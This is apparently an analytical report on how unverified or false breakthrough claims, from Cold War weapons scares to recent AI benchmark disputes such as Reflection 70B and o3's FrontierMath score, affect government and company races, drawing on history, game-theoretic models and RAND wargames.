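In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign specialists to Tokyo to hear about its project to build a new kind of computer. The ten-year project began the following April. The machines were meant to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, using many processors in parallel to perform 100 million to a billion inference steps per second. Existing machines managed tens of thousands. Planners hoped that people would eventually talk to these computers and use them to translate documents.

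Japan's Fifth Generation computer project was still a plan, and nobody in Tokyo claimed to have met its goals. But Japanese firms had recently taken much of the market for cars, televisions and memory chips, so the plan looked like a threat. *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a widely read book by the leading American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, made that case and called for a national response.

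Governments responded within about two years:

| Programme | Start | Planned or actual size |
|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research company shared by US firms | 1983 | Paid for by its member companies |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency | 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years |
| Alvey Programme, Britain | 1983 | £350 million, of which £200 million was public |
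| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | About 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for its first phase, half of it public |

The American defence programme alone cost more than twice the roughly $400 million that Japan spent on the project it was meant to counter.

Officials also had other motives. Robert Kahn, who ran computing research at DARPA, already wanted a much larger programme, and the Japanese plan helped him and his director win support for it in Congress. European officials had been trying to bring the continent's big electronics companies together since before the Tokyo conference. In both cases, as with the Soviet fusion resolution, news from abroad helped a proposal that its supporters had already begun to prepare.

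The outcome became clear after about ten years. By 1992 the Japanese researchers had built fast parallel machines of the kind they had planned, but ordinary computers had improved so much that few people wanted the new machines. Computers that could converse and translate remained far off. The ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

Most of the Western programmes had changed by then, though not because anyone had checked Japan's progress. DARPA cut its AI spending in the late 1980s after its own disappointing results. The Alvey Programme ended without a successor of the same size, while ESPRIT continued through several phases into the 1990s. The escalation was fairly easy to reverse because it consisted of research grants, which expire unless renewed. It also did little harm, since the money trained researchers and paid for useful work on chips and software, even though the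 machines that Western governments had feared were never built.

### Iraq, 2003

A government can also respond to an uncertain capability by attacking. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left alone, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme, and the Energy Department's experts doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had bought, an important piece of evidence, were meant for enriching uranium. Saddam Hussein kept it unclear whether Iraq had such weapons, partly because he did not want Iran to think him defenceless.

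United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the nuclear inspections told the Security Council that he had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and the head of the chemical and biological inspections estimated that he needed some more months. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. An American-led search team reported in the autumn of 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no significant nuclear programme.

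The inspectors therefore had a procedure for settling the question and had given a rough date. The US government chose to invade rather than wait, a decision it could not undo. Its officials had argued that waiting was more dangerous, and theorists of preventive action try to explain this reasoning.

### Claims that governments ignored

On 12 May 2010 North Korea's main state newspaper announced that the country's scientists had achieved nuclear fusion. Like Perón's claim, this one came from a secretive government and offered no data. South Korean specialists doubted it at once. No government is known to have raised its spending or changed its weapons plans because of it.

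The difference was what other governments already knew. In 1951 fusion was a new and secret subject, and few officials could judge how close anyone was. By 2010 several countries were jointly building a fusion reactor in France and publishing their results, so they learned nothing useful from North Korea's claim about what was possible. They also had their own evidence about its weapons from its nuclear tests in 2006 and 2009.

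The other fusion claim of the 1950s had a mixed effect. In January 1958 British newspapers reported that ZETA, a large machine at the Harwell laboratory, had heated a gas to 300 electronvolts, or about 3.5 million degrees. According to *Fusion divided* (2024), the optimistic official assessment soon had to be retracted in print. Researchers in the United States and the Soviet Union used ZETA to argue for bigger machines. Shafranov and colleagues describe two physicists in Moscow who had to guess ZETA's design from newspapers. They guessed wrong, but their calculations contributed to a Soviet machine that later outperformed its rivals.

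Governments, however, became more open that year. On 30 August the United States and Britain announced the declassification of their fusion programmes, and in September scientists from both sides of the Cold War compared designs at a conference in Geneva. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, one reason for the change was that officials no longer expected fusion research to produce a weapon soon. ZETA's false result therefore gave military leaders little cause for alarm.

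These episodes suggest that a government is less likely to escalate when it can judge the claim itself and would lose little by coming second. A disputed AGI claim would meet neither condition well, because outsiders often cannot test the model and officials may fear that a rival's lead would be permanent.

### Interested parties and real rivals

Self-interest could explain why so many people overestimated the enemy, even without honest mistakes. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argues that some groups, such as armed services and arms makers, benefit from an aggressive policy while the whole country bears the burden. These groups often control the information about the threat, and they exaggerate the danger. Several of them may also trade support by endorsing each other's alarms.

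Rendall and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They compare the technology industry's lobbying on China with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. They accept that some lobbyists probably believe what they say. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who finds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Even if he is right, the story could come true, because China may start racing once it believes the United States is racing.

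Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, made a similar complaint about Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner had predicted AGI by 2027 and a struggle with China for the survival of the free world, while raising money for an investment fund based on the same prediction. Kannegieter warned that leaders who believed this could justify almost anything to win.

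Snyder's theory fits the missile gap best. The Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles and stood to receive most of the American ones. Its intelligence chief dissented from the September 1961 estimate in favour of a larger number. The theory also explains part of the Fifth Generation scare, since Feigenbaum had helped to found AI companies and DARPA's managers wanted a bigger budget. It doesn't explain the fear of a German bomb well. The refugees who raised the alarm had no budget to protect, and Szilard had kept the idea of a chain reaction secret for years to keep it from Germany. People can also sincerely believe a claim that serves their interests. RAND depended on Air Force money, but its analysts were frightened enough to give up their pensions.

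The main reply to Snyder is that some feared rivals were real, and governments have also underestimated them. Houghton's dissertation on US atomic intelligence found that when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials had agreed that the earliest probable date was 1953. The same intelligence services had correctly judged by 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time. They judged correctly when their agents could enter the laboratories and read the files, which they could not do in the Soviet Union.

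Governments react to real advances much as they react to false ones, so the speed of a reaction does not show whether the threat is real. The United States exploded its first large thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952, and on 2 December Beria told Kurchatov that the Soviet equivalent was of "paramount importance", according to Physics Today. The Soviet reaction took a month, compared with six weeks for Perón's false claim, and in both cases a Soviet plan already existed.

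A warning can be weaker evidence when it comes from a group that profits from it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough, and an industry group then says that it is. If the group would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was not, the official's estimate should rise only to 27%. If the group would say so in either case, the estimate should stay at 20%. The group's financial interest alone is never a reason to lower it. Snyder's argument is a good reason to look for better evidence about a rival, but it does little to show that the rival is not close to a breakthrough.

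Sceptics can be wrong too. Kannegieter doubted that AGI would arrive by 2027, partly because language models could not reason or multiply long numbers reliably. By late 2026, AI systems had gone well beyond those limits. His warning about the political effects of alarm does not depend on that forecast, but an official who relied on the forecast would have been misled.

### What a handful of cases can support

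These cases are as selective as the famous scientific claims, because governments that heard a false claim and did nothing left few records. They show that mistaken beliefs can speed up a race, but not how often that happens.

| Belief | First large step | Belief refuted | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine fusion, March 1951 | May 1951, after 6 weeks | November 1952, after 20 months | Programmes grew |
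| German bomb, August 1939 | October 1941, after 26 months | November 1944, after 5 years | Bombs used on Japan, August 1945 |
| Missile gap, November 1957 | January 1958, after 2 months | September 1961, after nearly 4 years | Most missiles deployed after 1961 |
| Fifth Generation, October 1981 | 1983, after about 2 years | About 1992, after some 10 years | Grants lapsed or changed purpose |
| Iraqi weapons, October 2002 | March 2003, after 5 months | Autumn 2004, after 2 years | Occupation continued |

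The right-hand side of the table shows two programmes that continued even though a correction arrived before the hardest step to reverse. The correction came nine months before that step for the German bomb and thirteen months before it for the missile gap. By then, each programme had another justification and people whose careers depended on it. Faster checking of AI claims may therefore help less than expected unless somebody has agreed in advance to stop if a claim fails the check.

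Governments also had other reasons to act. The Manhattan Project began during a world war, and the missile build-up followed Sputnik, a real Soviet success. Western governments feared Japanese industry for reasons unrelated to inference machines. Historians can't observe what governments would have done without the mistaken beliefs, so any estimate of how much those beliefs contributed is rough.

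More examples widen the range of cases but would not remove the selection bias. *Are you really in a race?* adds the supposed "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American analysts expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers but only a few dozen existed. It also adds a Soviet mistake. President Nixon announced the end of the US biological weapons programme in November 1969 and kept his word, but Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat. They built the largest such programme in history, at least partly for that reason. A true statement that a rival has stopped may slow a race no more than a correction does if nobody can check the statement.

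The same essay imagines an "AGI gap", in which well-meaning experts call for a crash programme because they see more than a 10% chance that an opponent will build AGI first. It estimates that a programme matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy would cost about $84 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together planned to invest in 2025. Companies are already spending on the scale of the earlier crash programmes without a presidential order, so a mistaken belief about a rival would probably lead less to a new budget than to looser safety rules, tighter export controls or greater secrecy.

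## Game theory and simulated races: what an unverified claim does to rivals' choices

Researchers can use a mathematical model or tabletop game to change what one side believes while holding everything else fixed, which historians cannot do with the missile gap of 1957. None of the models below includes a false AGI claim, so the effect of one has to be inferred from how players respond to beliefs about a rival.

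### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets up the race that many later models adapt. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

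The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, when a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. That is enough to beat any fully cautious rival if µ is 0.5, but it seldom changes who wins if µ is 10.

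Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice, under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In each case, the maximum safety level is 1.

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/*k*, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*) when µ is below *k*, and *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.
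- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when µ is below *e*. Otherwise (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) is added to that figure.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
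|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability is dangerous when the top two teams are close, because the leader can see that it would lose if it took a little more care. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, but a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. If teams are less hostile to each other, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only their own, as in the last row.

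The result depends on the assumption that teams can know nothing about their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues defended this in 2013, arguing that nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That assumption fits less well now that companies constantly test their own models, so it is more useful to compare teams that know only their own capability with teams that also know their rivals'.

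### How much a small lead decides

In that model, a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They model two states, and the chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

Here e is the usual mathematical constant, the lead is the difference between the states' scores, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and over 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

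In one worked case, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6. Below that, two evenly matched states know that cutting corners would barely improve their odds, so they keep most of their precautions. Private knowledge is never safer than complete ignorance, which agrees with Armstrong and colleagues.

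Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states see a race as more decisive when they are confident about the remaining steps. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on several sides still published their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast what remained fairly well, and they spent heavily and kept the work secret. An AGI announcement could have a similar effect by persuading rivals that the method is known, even if it does not change their view of who is ahead.

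The model also gives a rough estimate of a false claim's effect. When luck plays no part and capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), up to 1, and the trailing state's is (1 − *e*) times that. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and a state is 0.8 ahead. If it knows this, it chooses a safety level of about 0.89, and the chance of disaster is 11%. If its rival falsely convinces it that its lead is only 0.1, it chooses 0.11, and if the rival convinces it that it is 0.8 behind, it chooses 0.09. In both cases the deceived state still wins, but with about a 90% chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.3, the rival's false claim to be 0.8 ahead raises the chance of disaster only from zero to 30%.

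A competitor that falsely claims a breakthrough gains nothing in the race. It still loses, and the disaster hurts it too. If it wanted to win, it would do better to look weak so that the leader relaxes. In a race like this, a false claim makes sense only if it wins over someone else, such as investors or voters.

Real rivals can also give up, which this model does not allow. Khrushchev hoped that his missile boasts would make the United States back down. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American build-up to Soviet capabilities being private, and argue that the Americans might not have taken such a risky course if the Soviet Union had publicly proved a large lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses when states deploy technologies before making them safe, finds that the rivals' hostility also matters. When rivals are only moderately hostile, a state that is behind does not use a risky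 technology unless it catches up.

### Accelerate or hold back

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The two-option choice suits governments, which rarely choose a safety level on a sliding scale. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both incur a shared penalty for the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates gets AGI first with probability *x*, which is less than a half.

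Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > shared cost

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so the left side is 2. If the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate even though both would be better off holding back, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If the shared cost is 3, neither country has a reason to accelerate while the other holds back.

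Mutual restraint lasts only while each country thinks the other is cautious. If one accelerates, both suffer the shared loss whatever the other does, so the other can't avoid it by holding back. In the example, the cautious country would get a payoff of 1 by holding back and 3 by accelerating too. A false claim is therefore most damaging when restraint would otherwise have worked, since it only has to convince one government that the other has already accelerated.

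Abraham and colleagues also model a race of many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain when that chance is low, because the countries then care more about the steady returns from ordinary progress. Using the numbers above with a shared cost of 1, accelerating is worth 1 more than restraint if AGI arrives in the current round. Suppose accelerating loses 0.1 in ordinary returns if AGI does not arrive. Then restraint holds if both countries put the chance of arrival at 5% a round and fails if they put it at 20%, with the break-even point at about 9%. An unverified AGI claim that raised their estimate past that point would end restraint without any change in the technology.

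Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found a similar effect of distance with a different method. They simulated a population of developers who copy the strategies that do well. Unsafe developers move faster, by 50% in the main example, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the final prize is near, unsafe developers take over unless the risk of a setback exceeds about 78%, even though everyone would be better off with safe development once the risk exceeds 33%. When the prize is very far off, the returns from each round matter more than winning, and safe strategies do much better. Applied to a false AGI claim, this would mean that developers who believed it would behave as if the prize were near.

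### Why one model favours a pause and another does not

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reached a more hopeful result than RAND's by changing one assumption. In their model, two countries each either pause or race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if a racing country wins and zero if a pausing country wins. Unlike in RAND's version, a country that pauses while its rival races can therefore still make the world safer, because it might get there first.

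That difference creates two thresholds for the cost of losing control of the AI, relative to the value of winning safely. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race where luck matters little, their formulas put the thresholds at about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both race. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to.

Both thresholds fall when luck plays a larger role in the race. If the paper's measure of uncertainty doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Consider a government that rates the harm from losing control at 5. When luck matters little, it would stop pausing if an announcement persuaded it that its rival had never paused. With more luck involved, it would keep pausing, because even a racing rival might well lose.

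Roussel and colleagues describe this measure as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. Higher uncertainty in their formula, like lower decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, makes a lead less likely to decide the winner. (An uncertainty of 0.2 equals a decisiveness of 5.) The formula leaves out uncertainty about how advanced the rival is now. Roussel and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would also make a pause possible in more cases, but they have not modelled it. Their result therefore does not show that unclear claims about a rival's progress make a pause easier.

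The largest apparent disagreement, over transparency, arises because the papers consider different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues find that danger increases when teams know how capable their rivals are, whereas Abraham and colleagues want countries to verify that their rivals are holding back.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how information about whether a rival has stopped affects a race. Two firms improve their technology until they choose to stop for good, and every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium.

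Trust matters as well as the speed of news. Each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, both firms race to ruin in every equilibrium. When trust is intermediate, they may stop immediately or never. Faster news can even hurt at first, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second.

If a company announced that it had AGI, rivals who had hoped it was slowing down would probably conclude that it was not, whether or not they believed the claim. They may need little evidence to conclude this, because a company that boasts of a breakthrough is unlikely to be holding back.

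### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can inform people whose interests partly agree, but that it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge. Two companies racing for the same prize have little reason to tell each other the truth, so an unverified announcement should not change a rival's choices much.

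A costly signal is an action that would be too difficult or expensive for someone whose claim was false. Michael Spence's classic example, from 1973, is a degree that able workers find easier to earn than less able ones. Wilbur Wright's flights at Le Mans were a costly signal, since nobody without a working aeroplane could have made them. Spending billions on a data centre is a weaker signal that a company has reached AGI, because a company that only hopes to reach it would do the same.

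For an AI company, letting outside testers use a model and publish what they find is probably the best signal available. It does the company little harm if the model is as good as the company says, but a lot if it is not. It works less well for claims of AGI, because without an agreed test the company can dispute any failure.

Rivals should also discount a company's AGI announcement, because the company may gain staff and investment whether or not the claim is true. Officials should discount an industry's warning about a foreign threat for the same reason.

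True and verifiable statements can also speed up a race. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can prove its AI has a dangerous ability. Publishing the proof helps outsiders defend themselves, but it is also evidence that the laboratory is advanced, since dangerous abilities are more common in advanced projects. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories with such proof are advanced. Of these advanced laboratories, 18% publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others, because an advanced laboratory loses more if a rival speeds up. A rival that hears a warning therefore puts the chance that the sender is advanced at 60% and speeds up about 61% of the time.

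Larger rewards for publishing warnings lead laboratories to publish more of them, and rivals then speed up more often after each one. If laboratories can also warn defenders confidentially, the rate in the example drops from 61% to 8%. These figures depend on inputs that Ding invented. The model also covers dangers that a laboratory can prove, and an AGI claim is not one of them.

There is some evidence that rumours alone can prompt a laboratory to act. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing that someone else had made a breakthrough. Starting early on a theorem puts nobody at risk, but the episode shows how quickly a laboratory can react. OpenAI also expanded its cybersecurity access programme after Anthropic disclosed a model with strong hacking abilities in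 April 2026. Ding is more cautious about this case, because the programme already existed and it is impossible to tell from public records whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's plans.

### How false claims dull a true one

An invented example, not taken from any of these models, shows how the frequency of false claims changes a rival's best response. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a competitor has a decisive lead. It announces a lead 90% of the time if it has one and 20% of the time if it does not.

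Out of 1,000 hypothetical situations, a competitor has a lead in 50 and announces it in 45. It has no lead in the other 950 and falsely announces one in 190. Only 45 of the 235 announcements are true, so a rival that hears one should raise its estimate of the chance that the competitor has a lead from 5% to about 19%. If the competitor made false announcements in 2% of the situations where it had no lead, instead of 20%, there would be 19 of them, and the rival's estimate would rise to about 70%.

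The earlier comparison of false alarms and late responses applies again, with *p* as the rival's new belief, *C* as the cost of a needless reaction and *D* as the loss from a late one. Waiting for proof is better when

(1 − *p*) × *C* > *p* × *D*

Let *C* be 3.

| | False announcements in 20% of cases | False announcements in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after an announcement | 19% | 70% |
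| Share of announcements that are false | 81% | 30% |
| Loss *D* above which reacting at once is better | 12.7 | 1.3 |

A government that would lose 10 by reacting late should wait if false claims are common, so it responds late to every true announcement. If false claims are rare, it should react at once. Its average loss from announcements over all 1,000 situations is 0.45 in the first case and about 0.06 in the second. The government acts sensibly in both cases, but it loses about eight times as much in the first because other people's false claims have made the announcement less informative.

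If the government would lose 30, it should react at once in both cases. Where false claims are common, four out of five of its reactions are then to false claims. Frequent false claims therefore lead to late responses when the stakes are moderate and to false alarms when they are very high. Advocates of racing to AGI usually describe the stakes as very high, so a government that believes them is more likely to react to false alarms than to respond late.

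The result is sensitive to the starting belief. With false announcements at 20%, a prior of 1% rises to only about 4% after an announcement, whereas a prior of 20% rises to 53%. The result also changes if real leaders keep quiet, as Ding's advanced laboratories tend to. If a true leader announced its lead only 30% of the time, an announcement would raise the 5% belief to only about 7%, and silence would lower it to only 4.4%.

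An outside check helps a good deal even if it is imperfect. Suppose true claims pass a test 90% of the time and false ones pass 10% of the time. A pass would raise a rival's belief that the claim is true from 19% to about 68%, almost as much as if false announcements had been rare. This only helps a rival that can wait for the result.

### Attacking before the rival succeeds

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war as a catastrophic risk. If states think AGI would let one country dominate the rest, each has a reason to attack before a rival gets it, particularly if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use it that way.

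The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explained in 2014 why uncertainty makes preventive wars possible. Suppose one state could gain a great deal of power by developing a weapon, and another would rather attack than let it. If everyone could see the programme, the first state would not start it, because it would expect the attack. If the programme is hard to see, the first state may try in secret, and the second must act on doubtful evidence and may attack a country that has no programme. They illustrated this with the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

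In 2016, Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe modelled a state that receives imperfect intelligence over time about a rival's progress towards a weapon. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the existence of a programme does. A state can tolerate a programme that is far from completion and check on it again later, but it cannot wait when it thinks the weapon is nearly ready.

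AI laboratories have said openly for years that they are trying to build AGI, so rivals already know that their programmes exist. A false claim that AGI is months away would instead raise a government's estimate of the chance that a rival will gain a decisive lead. Using the invented example again, suppose an attack would do the government 3 units of harm and a rival's decisive lead would do it 20. Attacking is the better choice if the chance of a lead exceeds 15%. Before the announcement the chance is 5%, and the government does nothing. Afterwards it is 19%, and the government attacks, although the claim is probably false. This calculation leaves out retaliation and assumes that the attack works. Allowing for retaliation or failure would raise the threshold.

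In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed to turn this danger into a source of stability. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would not bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly, then through open cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. They also propose that states agree on the steps of escalation and on ways of inspecting one another's projects.

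A false claim would strain this arrangement because sabotage has to come early to be useful. Destroying a data centre before training finishes delays a project, but afterwards copies of the trained model may exist elsewhere. A rival that heard "we have AGI" would have little time to check, and might think it was already too late. Governments that took the doctrine seriously would want to act on forecasts instead, and those forecasts would include companies' boasts about next year's models.

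The threat of sabotage might make false claims rarer, because a claim that invites an attack is risky to make. But a private company benefits from its own boast, while its country would bear most of the harm from an attack. If the threat did deter false claims, it would also deter genuine leaders from announcing their progress, leaving rivals less certain about who is ahead. Inspections would be a better remedy than the threat alone, provided that inspectors could distinguish a dangerous model from a merely impressive one within weeks.

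### People playing at a race

The models assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people paired in simulated AI races. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round.

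The data did not support the researchers' preregistered predictions. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

Looking for other patterns afterwards, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. This was the strongest result (*p* = 0.002 in the fullest analysis). The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being further ahead made a player less likely to choose unsafe development after a round when both had played safe, but this was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113).

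If the first pattern holds up, a false report that a rival had cut corners might be as harmful as a false report of a breakthrough. However, the players always saw their opponent's real moves, so nobody could bluff. They were also individuals playing a short game, not companies with boards and regulators.

Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game, is richer and much less controlled. Participants play the governments of the United States and China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and facilitators guide them through several years of imagined AI progress. In 2024, facilitators reported on 43 games played over four years. They described races as destabilising and said players often reached international agreements that were hard to keep robust. They also said cybersecurity mattered a great deal and sudden crises could redirect a game.

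Those lessons rest on what facilitators noticed and remembered, not on a comparison between games with and without some feature. The designers also decide how fast AI improves in the game and what it can do, so any race that follows partly reflects their assumptions. Such games are better evidence of which moves people consider than of how often governments would make them.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario that presents players with an unverified AGI claim. Participants advise the US president under a simulated national security adviser. US intelligence first tells them that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. A leading American company then says that it has crossed a performance threshold that it calls AGI, and asks for government support.

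Participants recognised that they had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to do so quickly. But their recommendations depended heavily on what they already believed. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants also often recommended investment and looser energy rules to help American companies.

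All six runs in Two Moonshots combined the company's claim with alarming news about China, so the results cannot show how much of the response was due to the claim. A more informative design would give some groups the claim alone and others the claim with a failed outside test.

RAND has used the same format for other crises. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report four runs in which a simulated committee of the National Security Council dealt with a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report ten exercises on an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants. RAND researcher Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of runs.

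The growing number of runs makes it less likely that one unusual group explains a result, but it does not make the decisions more realistic. Participants spend two hours on a problem that a real government would handle over days or weeks, using its own intelligence and consulting allies. They also know that their recommendations will not be carried out, so a player who calls for an emergency programme does not have to find the money for it or explain a year later why the company's claim was wrong.

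## AI claims since 2024: how they were checked and how quickly

The advisers in RAND's exercises had two hours to decide how much to trust a company's announcement. Checking real AI announcements since 2024 has taken anywhere from a few hours to several months, and some contained nothing to check.

### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, the head of a small start-up that made AI writing tools, announced Reflection 70B and called it the world's best open-source model. He said he had trained Meta's free Llama 3.1 model to notice and correct its own mistakes. He reported that Reflection 70B matched or beat the leading commercial models on several standard tests.

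Shumer had also published the weights, so anyone with the right hardware could run the model. Two days later Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported that Reflection scored lower than ordinary Llama 3.1. Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong and offered testers a hosted version. That version scored better, but testers could only send it questions and read the replies. Users soon found signs that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing those replies.

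Shumer apologised on 10 September for getting ahead of himself. On 2 October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, published an investigation. He denied that the hosted version had used Claude, but admitted that a bug in his scoring program had inflated two maths scores. One of them fell from 79.7% to 70.8% after he fixed the bug.

Tests of the weights exposed the problem in two days, but the hosted version kept the argument going for weeks because outsiders could not tell which model they were testing.

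### Scores for a model that nobody else could run

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and advertised its second place on LMArena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Readers noticed almost at once that the second-place model was an experimental version tuned for conversation. LMArena then ranked the version Meta had released, and by 11 April it stood 32nd.

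OpenAI's o3 was harder to check. In December 2024, months before releasing it, OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored below 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. Epoch said that OpenAI might also have used more computing power on each problem, and that the set of problems had changed between the two tests.

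The December figure may well have been accurate for the model that OpenAI tested. But OpenAI never released that model, so no outsider can repeat the test. Later models have far exceeded both figures, so few people now have reason to ask whether the December figure was accurate.

### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by his fellow mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, because "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained solutions. Weil deleted the post, and the matter was over within about a day.

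The dispute ended quickly because Weil's colleagues had named the problems and the list's maintainer could explain what his label meant, so nobody had to run an experiment. OpenAI's researchers reasonably pointed out that finding forgotten papers in obscure journals is useful work.

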